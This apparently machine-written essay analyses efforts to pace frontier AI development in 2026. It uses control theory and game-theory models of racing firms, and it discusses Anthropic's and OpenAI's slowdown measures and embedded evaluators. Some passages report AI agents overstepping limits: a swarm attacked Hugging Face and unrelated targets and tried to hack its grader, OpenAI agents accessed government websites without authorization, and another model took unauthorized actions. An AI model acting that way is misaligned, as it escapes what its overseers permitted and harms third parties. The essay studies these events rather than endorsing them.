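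Engineers therefore stay far from the theoretical limits. In his lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) shows that feedback on a process with growth rate p and delay T must amplify some disturbances by a factor of at least e^(pT), and he suggests keeping pT below about 0.33. He gives the example of balancing a stick on end. Short sticks fall faster than long ones, so a person with a reaction lag of 0.07 seconds can balance only a stick longer than about half a metre. A camera-based system with a lag of 0.02 seconds can balance one of four centimetres.

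By that standard, a regulator facing a nine-month doubling time should respond within about four months. The standard is a rule of thumb for machines, and a regulator might accept larger swings than an engineer would, but four months is probably still a better planning figure than 13.

The regulator can get within the limit by shortening the delay T, for example by placing assessors inside the companies instead of waiting for model releases. It can also lower the growth rate p by weakening the developers' reactions to each other. In the earlier example, reducing k from 0.9 to 0.7 cuts the growth rate from 0.3 to 0.1 per year and raises the theoretical limit on delay from 3.3 years to 10. An agreement that slows a race without stopping it can therefore make the race much easier to regulate.

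### What else a controller needs

Speed is only one requirement. Åström lists four things that a controller should do: reduce the effect of outside disturbances, avoid feeding too much measurement noise into the system, keep working when the process changes, and make the output follow its target. These goals conflict. For example, a rule that uses the rate of change tolerates more delay but is more sensitive to noise. When Artificial Analysis revised its benchmarks in October, a regulator responding to the rate of change would have seen open-weight models suddenly fall behind, although only the benchmarks had changed.

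The regulator's measures also have to be strong enough. If its toughest measure can reduce effort by at most U per year, beyond the reduction needed to hold effort at the target, then an excess larger than U/p will keep growing whatever the regulator does. With a nine-month doubling time, this threshold equals about 13 months of reductions at rate U. A regulator that waits for conclusive evidence may find that the right policy now requires stronger measures than it has.

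Institutions have problems that machines don't. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that control requires a way to set and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; a wide enough range of responses; and enough agreement between the goals of the people and bodies involved. Richardson's equations with delay capture two of the failures they describe, lagging indicators and badly timed interventions, but don't model agreement between goals. A government that wants to slow its AI companies and also wants them to beat foreign rivals may respond weakly however good its data is.

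### What the equations leave out

Richardson said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". AI companies do think ahead, which can make a race either faster or slower than the equations predict. A developer that expects a cap on its computing power next year may rush to train its next model now, while one that expects its rival to match every increase may decide that an increase is pointless. Fixed values of k and a cannot show whether foresight will speed up the race or slow it down.

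The growth rate is also constant in the model, whereas AI progress may come in jumps or accelerate. If AI models increasingly do the research that produces their successors, the doubling time could shrink while the regulator's procedures take as long as before. A six-month delay is within the theoretical limit for a nine-month doubling time, but exceeds it once the doubling time drops to about four months. A rule could therefore fail suddenly after working for years, without any earlier sign of trouble.

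The model also assumes that the regulator's measurements are perfectly accurate, though delayed. A real regulator would have a delayed, noisy estimate of something only loosely related to danger.

Companies can also respond to the rule itself. A developer that knows which number triggers a restriction can keep that number down, for example by moving work to a subsidiary, holding back a strong model from testing, or classifying capability research as something else. The regulator would then see effort return to its target and ease the restriction, while the race continued in places it wasn't measuring.

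## Anthropic's 2026 proposal to slow the frontier and its own delay

In September 2026, Dario Amodei published a plan to slow the frontier. Its first step is to place assessors inside AI companies, which is one way to shorten a regulator's delay. His main rivals endorsed the plan within hours, but Anthropic acted alone when he delayed the training of its next model in November.

### The Hugging Face incident and the summer pauses

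The plan was partly a response to a break-in that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, during a security test. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. He says some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

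OpenAI slowed down first. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, attributed the slowdown to the incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI then resumed some of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold. It also introduced new monitoring, which it expected to use about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. This extra computing could continue after the pause ends, so in Richardson's terms it raises *a*, the burden of a developer's own effort, instead of cutting effort once.

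Anthropic also had incidents, two of which led it to stop training unreleased models for several weeks. It revealed the pause around the start of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one of the two incidents, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions.

Outsiders had little way to check either pause. Liu quotes the suspicion that companies might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, since a safety pause and a failed run look much the same from outside.

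### Two reasons and three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. He thought this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Other companies had had similar but less severe incidents,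 so he wanted every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

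Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step, which let outsiders monitor the company but did not require it to slow down. He asked governments to require the same of its competitors, but only Anthropic was bound, and only by this first step. The second step contained the limits on speed, and he noted that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. He also thought that democracies could safely slow down by no more than their lead over China.

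### What the rivals said and did

Sam Altman was already considering something similar. The day before the essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be hard to reach.

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the public responses took nine hours. An hour after the essay came out, Elon Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right." Musk had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman then wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier." In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That evening, Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind,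 called the direction correct but said "the details need working through."

None of these posts committed anyone to a limit or a date. Altman's decision about the share sale came closest to a real sacrifice, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for it. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the essay would be either a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies they govern, or an election-season stunt.

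OpenAI did slow some of its work that month. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. On September 28, OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" when unauthorized behavior was considered. This partly answers Sacks, but OpenAI was reacting to problems with its own models, and it released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later.

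A slowdown is harder to find at Google, which continued its rapid releases into mid-November. Some of that work must have begun before September, so the releases don't prove that Google ignored the essay. Musk's three words didn't commit SpaceXAI to any change.

By October, the discussion had turned to details. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had taken OpenAI's employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. It predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

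OpenAI set out its own idea on November 30, hours after Amodei published a second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Such a limit might matter a great deal later, but it would not necessarily slow a company that is still some way below it.

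### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic kept its September commitment. By the end of November it had given employee-like access to METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank supervisor answers to an authority that can penalize the bank, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators in and could presumably ask them to leave. He does give them a broad job, which is to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. An evaluator who watches training may notice a jump in capability months before the public sees it.

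Evaluators could also have settled the doubts about the summer pauses by confirming that training had stopped and why. Such checks would make cheating easier to detect, and repeated cooperation depends on detecting it. But rivals benefit only if the evaluators can share their findings with them, and Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI or Google by letting evaluators inspect its own work.

### The measures of November 30

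Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing alone. Most prominently, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei was willing to extend it.

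Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, as CyberScoop reported.

As a third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei presented this as an experiment and a small first step.

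Only the waiting period directly addresses the first of his September reasons, the speed of AI-driven research. A pause in public releases protects people from misuse, but Anthropic's researchers can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one unless the company restricts that too. The pretraining delay is aimed more at theft and misalignment.

A less noticed change, the reassignment of staff, may matter more than any of these. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. One hundred people working for six weeks supply about 12 person-years of labor. If they stay, they supply 100 person-years every year, and the teams that make models more capable lose the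 same amount.

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened that morning. They had been trading for less than two weeks, after a share sale that raised $81 billion. Investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster. This is some evidence that a listed company can afford to slow down, but also some evidence that this particular delay cost little, and one morning's trading is too little to show which explanation is right.

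### Whether six weeks is long

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right by that measure, since a company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it in six weeks, and public scores suggest that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is shorter than that.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly understates the effect, but the true effect would have to be many times larger than the estimate to approach six weeks.

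The gap is so large because Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping its research. In those six weeks its staff can still test new algorithms, run smaller experiments and use their existing models to help. They may then start the large run in January with better methods than they would have had in November. They mostly lose six weeks of help from the new model. Suppose that help would have made research 6% faster. Going without it for 42 days would then set research back by 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days. The 6% is invented to show how an estimate of this size can arise.

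By the same reasoning, Anthropic is sacrificing less than it first appears. If its research continues at nearly full speed, its next large model may arrive six weeks late and it could lose customers, but its researchers fall only a few days behind. Amodei's figure is best read as an estimate of how late a product will be, while the AI Futures Project's is best read as an estimate of how long the danger is put off.

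Stopping all research for six weeks would have set Anthropic back much further, but unless others slowed down too, it would have delayed the danger by at most the length of Anthropic's lead.

The estimate of two or three days also leaves out the delay's stated purpose, which was to make the next model safer and harder to steal. If six weeks of security work stops a thief from copying the weights, the benefit could far exceed that of a few days' slowdown. The estimate is still evidence against treating the delay as a way to slow the frontier. The same forecasters expect more from the 14-day waiting period, provided that Anthropic maintains it as AI takes over more of the research.

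Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. It would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. A six-week delay is a reasonable first step on Amodei's view, but it is a tiny fraction of the time the AI Futures Project thinks is needed.

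### The race to the top

A short delay could still have a large effect if other companies copied it. This is the idea behind what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which competition pushes companies towards safer practices. He says competitors can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and that responsible practices attract good researchers, which gives competitors a reason to match those practices. He also says that sharing analyses of the risks helps the public oversee the industry.

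His best example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is believable because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers.

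The leader has the most influence, and Amodei accepts that the race to the top works better from first place. He acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but thinks Anthropic's record shows that the trade has been worthwhile. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and that some of them argue it has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

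Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices, and draws its competitors into both. This is a bad trade if even the best existing safety practices are inadequate, as he believes they are. He also notes that Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic could therefore fall back a little, keep much of its influence and speed up its competitors less.

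The record so far fits a limited version of Amodei's claim. The use of embedded evaluators has spread, at least as a promise. Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, and a White House agreement later recommended them for the whole industry. Embedding evaluators takes staff time and reduces a company's privacy, but it doesn't make the company fall behind its competitors. It is harder to get competitors to copy a delay. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. The delay kept Anthropic from starting the commercial race, but it did not make other companies wait. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, months before Claude was on sale, and the race began without Anthropic.

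### Whether the leaders could simply agree

The problem may be simpler than this makes it look. In April, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* what stops a handful of people from agreeing to pause. She named Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, whom she described as rich, powerful and clever, and who all say that AI could be a huge danger to humanity. If they talked and decided they wanted a mutual pause, she found it hard to believe that they could not persuade the other people they needed or work out how to verify it. She also asked whether anyone had tried calling China's leader, and whether there was nothing he wanted.

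Five months later, the four men she had named endorsed a slower pace on the same day. This supports part of her argument. After years of rivalry they could still agree in public, and they did so without a treaty or a summit. Altman had even raised a coordinated pause with his staff.

No joint pause had followed by the end of November, but that doesn't refute Grace's argument, which depends on the leaders wanting one. Amodei rejects a halt, and OpenAI's leaders consider it imperative to keep building. They all want to go more slowly, but they could still disagree about how slow is slow enough. Grace may well be right that these four could arrange a pause if they were determined to, but the events of the autumn give more reason to doubt their determination than their ability.

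The slowdown also faces outside obstacles. Plaintiffs have already sued over it under antitrust law. Meta and the Chinese developers were not among the four, and each could gain ground while the four held back. Determined leaders could still have asked the government for legal protection and made their own restraint conditional on the others joining.

On November 30, Amodei and Altman each published a different limit within hours of each other. Amodei's restricts how soon a company may use a new model to build the next one, and Altman's restricts how far a future superintelligence may surpass people. A company could comply with either limit while breaking the other.

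## When two profit-seeking firms slow down without a regulator

Demis Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard. In September they published *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models two firms that care only about profit and have no agreement to enforce. The firms can still slow down together if the danger is large enough and each quickly learns what the other is doing.

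### Two firms choosing their speeds

Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds, so a pause freezes capability without reducing it. Neither firm can affect the safety threshold, X, which rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. The threshold represents the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared.

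The danger depends on D, how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. A disaster can occur only when D is positive, at a hazard rate λ that may rise with D. It permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Models already built stay dangerous during a pause until the threshold rises to their level.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability A′ earns profit at the rate

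e^(αA − βA′), where α > β > 0.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. Each firm maximizes its expected profit, discounted at rate r, and ignores the harm a disaster would do to anyone else. Slowing down would be easier to sustain if firms took that harm into account.

The racing strategy is to develop at speed 1 whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on the state of the race:

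| State of the race | What a pacing firm does |
|---|---|
| Level with its rival, below the threshold | Races |
| Level, at the threshold | Matches the threshold's speed, g |
| Level, slightly above the threshold | Pauses until the threshold catches up |
| Level, far above the threshold | Races |
| Behind | Races until it draws level |
| Ahead | Races or waits for its rival, whichever pays better |

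This is feedback, like the regulator's rule in the delayed version of Richardson's equations. The firm sets its speed based on D and the gap between itself and its rival. But each firm uses feedback for its own profit, and nobody holds the race to a target. The two firms' rules must be an equilibrium at every possible combination of D and the gap. A firm needs to know only the current positions, not who sped up first or what anyone promised.

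### How much danger it takes

Suppose the firms are level at the threshold, and the hazard is a constant λ whenever either is above it. If both match the threshold's speed forever, they face no risk and their profits grow at g(α − β). As a multiple of its current profit rate, each firm's future is then worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow faster, but the hazard acts like extra discounting. Each firm's future is worth

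R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

A firm can secure at least R by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival cannot overtake it, so the risk is the same as if both raced, and its profits are at least as high. Joint pacing therefore cannot last if R exceeds P, which is the case when

λ < (1 − g)(α − β).

Now suppose the rival always races, and a firm with a small lead at the threshold considers slowing down alone. At speed g it removes the danger for as long as it stays ahead. That saves it the hazard λ but costs it (1 − g)α in profit growth, so it prefers to race when

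λ < (1 − g)α.

This cutoff is higher than the one for joint pacing because a firm that slows alone bears the whole cost. When both firms slow, each recovers part of that cost because its rival also progresses more slowly.

In the paper's main example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, which puts the hazard cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in an assurance game. Above 1, the pacing strategies form an equilibrium but the racing strategies do not. At a hazard of 0.9, joint pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.400 and joint racing 1/2.9 = 0.345. Both firms would be 16% better off pacing, but they may still race if each expects the other to.

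A hazard below 0.5 is low only compared with the profit from going fast. At 0.4, racing has a payoff of 0.417, and the firms choose to race. The chance of disaster is then 33% within one unit of time, and disaster is certain if the race lasts long enough. Firms that discount the future this heavily accept that risk, but a danger too small to make them slow down may still be too large for everyone else.

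If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to the *effective hazard*, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

### A leader that slows first

In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is proportional to D and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader races, its future is worth 0.345. If it slows to the threshold's speed, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and its future is worth 0.340 because it gave up its lead for a brief period of safety. If the rival paces once it has drawn level, the leader's future is worth 0.370 by the paper's formula for a waiting leader.

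The possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, so the leader should slow down even if it thinks the chance that the rival will join it is as low as 17%.

The leader cannot tell in advance which kind of rival it has, because both kinds race until they catch up. Google's rapid releases in the autumn of 2026 are consistent with either kind. The leader can learn from its rival's speed only after the rival has caught up, and by then the leader has lost its lead.

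A larger lead makes a profit-seeking leader less willing to wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the leader waits for a follower that is up to 0.29 units behind and otherwise races forever. At a hazard of 0.6, it waits only if the gap is 0.04 or less. Carlsmith's idea of burning a lead suggests the opposite, since a company far ahead has more time for safety. Both can be right, because the company with the most time to spare also has the most profit to lose by letting its rival catch up.

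Whether firms slow down also depends on how late they start. At a constant hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms will pause only if they are no more than 0.06 units above the threshold, which means waiting about 0.12 units of time. Further above it, where they are in more danger, they would lose too much growth and face too much risk while waiting, so they race until disaster. The same firms would have willingly paced themselves if they had started at the threshold.

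### How long a firm can hide its progress

In the setups so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. The paper's last setup adds a lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it. The model becomes visible to the rival, earns profit and creates danger only once the firm deploys it.

Suppose both firms are pacing and one secretly starts to race. Once its rival discovers the deception and races as well, the cheat keeps the lead of L(1 − g) described earlier. With a constant hazard, the value of cheating is

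B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds.

The first integral covers the period in which the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. With the numbers of the main example, this becomes

B(L) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)].

Pacing survives as long as B(L) is no more than 0.4, the value of pacing. At a hazard of 0.9, the largest L that sustains pacing solves 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L) = 0.4, so e^(−2.4L) is 0.232 and L is 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, the equation is 0.4762 − 0.0916e^(−2.1L) = 0.4, so e^(−2.1L) is 0.832 and L is only 0.09.

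| Hazard | Value of joint racing | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.339 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | any |

The last row follows from the case in which the rival never discovers the cheating. Cheating is then worth 1/(1.5 + λ). When the hazard λ is 1 or more, this is at most 0.4, so a firm would rather pace even if it could race in secret forever.

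These lags do not translate directly into months, because the model's unit of time is arbitrary. If a unit is a year, the firms discount the future at an implausible 300% a year, and the longest tolerable lags are about seven months and one month. If it is a decade, they discount at 30% a year, and the limits are about six years and 11 months. The relative change is more informative. Cutting the hazard by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, cuts the tolerable lag to a seventh, so firms that see only moderate danger need very good information about each other.

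The paper gives embedded evaluators, such as those Anthropic has let in, as an example of how to shorten the lag. In the delayed version of Richardson's equations, old readings misled the regulator, but with two firms and no regulator, they make cheating profitable.

Shorter lags make pacing possible but do not guarantee it. Joint racing remains an equilibrium of this version at every lag, even at high hazards, because when two firms are level, neither can reduce the danger by slowing alone. For better monitoring to lead to pacing, each firm also needs some reason to expect restraint from the other.

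The assumption that undeployed models are harmless is hard to accept after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. If internal models are dangerous too, a firm that cheats on the slowdown takes on risk immediately, which makes cheating somewhat less attractive, but also exposes its rival to a danger the rival cannot see.

### The threat of renewed racing

In the middle range of danger, the chance to make hidden progress tempts each firm to cheat, and only a threat can offset that temptation. As in Dasdan's repeated game, each firm threatens to race forever once it sees the other cheat, which game theorists call a grim trigger. The threat is credible in this range even though carrying it out would hurt both firms. If each firm expects the other to race from then on, its best reply is to race too, provided that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α.

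When racing is worth more than joint pacing, no threat can keep both firms pacing permanently, because each firm can secure the value of racing by itself. With no lag and a grim trigger, where each firm races forever once the other has raced, permanent joint pacing is possible exactly when its value (P) is at least the value of racing (R).

The threat of a permanent race still has two weaknesses. One false alarm is enough to start the race, and a benchmark revision like the one in October could look like a rival's sudden progress. Two firms that had just fallen back into racing would also both gain by slowing down again, and if they expect to do that, the threat does not deter them. When the firms can see each other's progress immediately, the ordinary pacing strategy avoids both problems. The firm that is behind catches up, and then both slow down again if they are not too far above the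 threshold.

Cooperation between firms isn't always safe either, because they cooperate for profit. If they are patient enough, with r + λ less than α, they can both do better by taking turns than by pacing. One races ahead at some risk while the other waits, and a grim trigger enforces the turns. The main example does not meet the patience condition.

*Racing to Ruin* examines the firms' confidence in each other. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in every equilibrium the race ends no later than the point where a firm would stop even if it thought its rival would never advance again. If the delay in detecting a stop is long enough, they may race until disaster. With a shorter delay they eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival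 has stopped. On average they overshoot by an amount of the same order as the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race to ruin in every equilibrium. At intermediate trust, they might stop at once or never. High trust makes it unlikely that two rational firms race forever. At intermediate trust, modestly faster detection can make an agreement to stop together collapse, because each firm loses little by waiting to see its rival stop and may refuse to stop first. A larger improvement in detection restores the agreement, because if one firm stops alone, a rational rival soon follows.

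### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the older model that showed how competition leads teams to skimp on safety. The model also has a less welcome result about information. It has n teams, with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e measures the enmity between teams.

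With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, there is no risk if neither team knows either team's capability, because both take full precautions. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public.

Public information is dangerous here because it reveals close races. The leading team chooses a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability and e is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, its safety level is 0.3 and it has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. A team that did not know how close its rival was would have been more careful on average. Public information is safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with cutting corners (a low μ). If e and μ are both 0.5, two teams face a 78% risk when each knows only its own capability and a 67% risk when both capabilities are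 public. The risk is lower still, at 50%, when neither team knows any capabilities, including its own.

The two models differ mainly in what a firm can do with information about its rival. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once, so a team that learns about its rival can decide how much safety to give up, but it cannot reward restraint or respond to cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms learn about each other while they can still change speed, and a firm slows down partly because its rival will see if it doesn't.

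The older model also gives the whole prize to the leading team, however small its lead, whereas in the later one profits rise smoothly with the lead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) test the older model's assumption in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by making victory partly a matter of luck. Rivals then compete less if they learn that they are far apart and more if they learn that they are close. In their model, public information is worse than private information only when small leads are highly decisive, and it is often safer in less decisive races.

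Anthropic and OpenAI are almost level on public scores, and if the first company to automate AI research wins outright, a small lead could be decisive. Publishing exact capability scores might then encourage companies to cut corners. An evaluator could instead confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how capable its best AI model is. That kind of information supports restraint in the later model of the race, and it reveals less about capabilities, which is the information that makes the race dangerous in the older model.

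In Ding's model, safety warnings also reveal a developer's progress, so rewarding developers for warnings can make rivals more likely to speed up. Over a range of rewards, doubling a developer's total benefit from reporting doubles the chance that each warning makes the rival speed up, and quadruples the overall chance that the rival speeds up. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings sharply reduces the rival's response to each public warning. In both this model and the pacing model, a rival speeds up when it learns that it may be behind. That reaction discourages cheating in the pacing model, but it discourages honest warnings in Ding's.

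Sharing the research itself is a more radical form of openness. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

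### More firms, disputed risks and faster safety research

Coordination is easiest with two firms. *Racing to Ruin* extends its limit on how far firms go to any number of firms that can observe one another immediately, since each can count on the others to see it stop and then stop too. But all of them must be willing to stop. If each of five firms had an independent 90% chance of stopping when the others did, the chance that all five would stop would be 59%. Adding firms may also intensify competition. In Gan's model, each lab has more reason to hurry when there are more labs, provided that the danger from the industry as a whole does not depend on their number. If one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a critical market size above which firms race to build human-level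 AI even though they expect to be worse off if they achieve it.

The firms in the pacing model also agree about the danger. Suppose instead that A puts the hazard at 0.9 and B at 0.4. B values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.400, so it races. A then races too, since 0.9 is below the level at which it would slow down alone. The same problem arises in the one-off game between a worried developer and a confident one. The threat of renewed racing does not help here, because B prefers racing to pacing.

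The two firms could also agree about the hazard but disagree about where the threshold is. A pacing firm races below the threshold and pauses slightly above it. A company that thinks current safety methods can handle its next model will race in good conscience, and a more worried rival will think it is cheating. Nobody can measure X well enough to settle the argument, and I expect this disagreement to cause more trouble in practice than any dispute about the size of λ.

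People may not behave like these firms. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' unsafe choices depended on their position in the race and their opponent's actions. This fits the model's followers, who always race. But the researchers found this pattern in exploratory analysis. Unsafe choices also put only the player who made them at risk, so the experiment cannot show how people respond to a shared disaster.

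The most consequential simplification may be the assumption that nobody can speed up safety research. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 in the main example would lower the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.8. A constant hazard of 0.9 would then be high enough to rule out the racing equilibrium. When safety progresses faster, firms that keep to the threshold can grow faster, so they give up less by holding back. But if the hazard rises in proportion to D, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

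A firm that sped up safety research would share the benefit with its rival. The same increase in g raises the value of pacing from 0.400 to 0.417 for both firms, whoever paid for it, so each would like the other to pay. Emery and colleagues find a similar problem when the danger depends on everyone's precautions, since each competitor can rely on the others' efforts.

In Gan's illustrative model, three labs build safety knowledge through research. At full speed, each devotes 5% of its compute to safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure taken from an AI Futures Project scenario. Requiring every lab to devote 25% would speed up safety learning by about 62% but reduce the risk only to 53.6%. Slowing all three to a common pace would reduce it to 4.1%. These results depend heavily on assumptions, particularly that half of ordinary safety learning needs only time and that extra compute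 has diminishing returns. If the results are roughly right, devoting more compute to safety is a poor substitute for slowing down.

The rate g might also depend on how capable current models are. Amodei's argument that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little implies that g was then close to zero. At g = 0 the cutoffs in the example rise to 1 and 2, and two firms facing a hazard of 0.9 would have no reason to pace. If today's models are much better subjects for safety research, and can do some of that research themselves, restraint could make commercial sense now even though it didn't in 2023.

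## The antitrust suit over the AI slowdown

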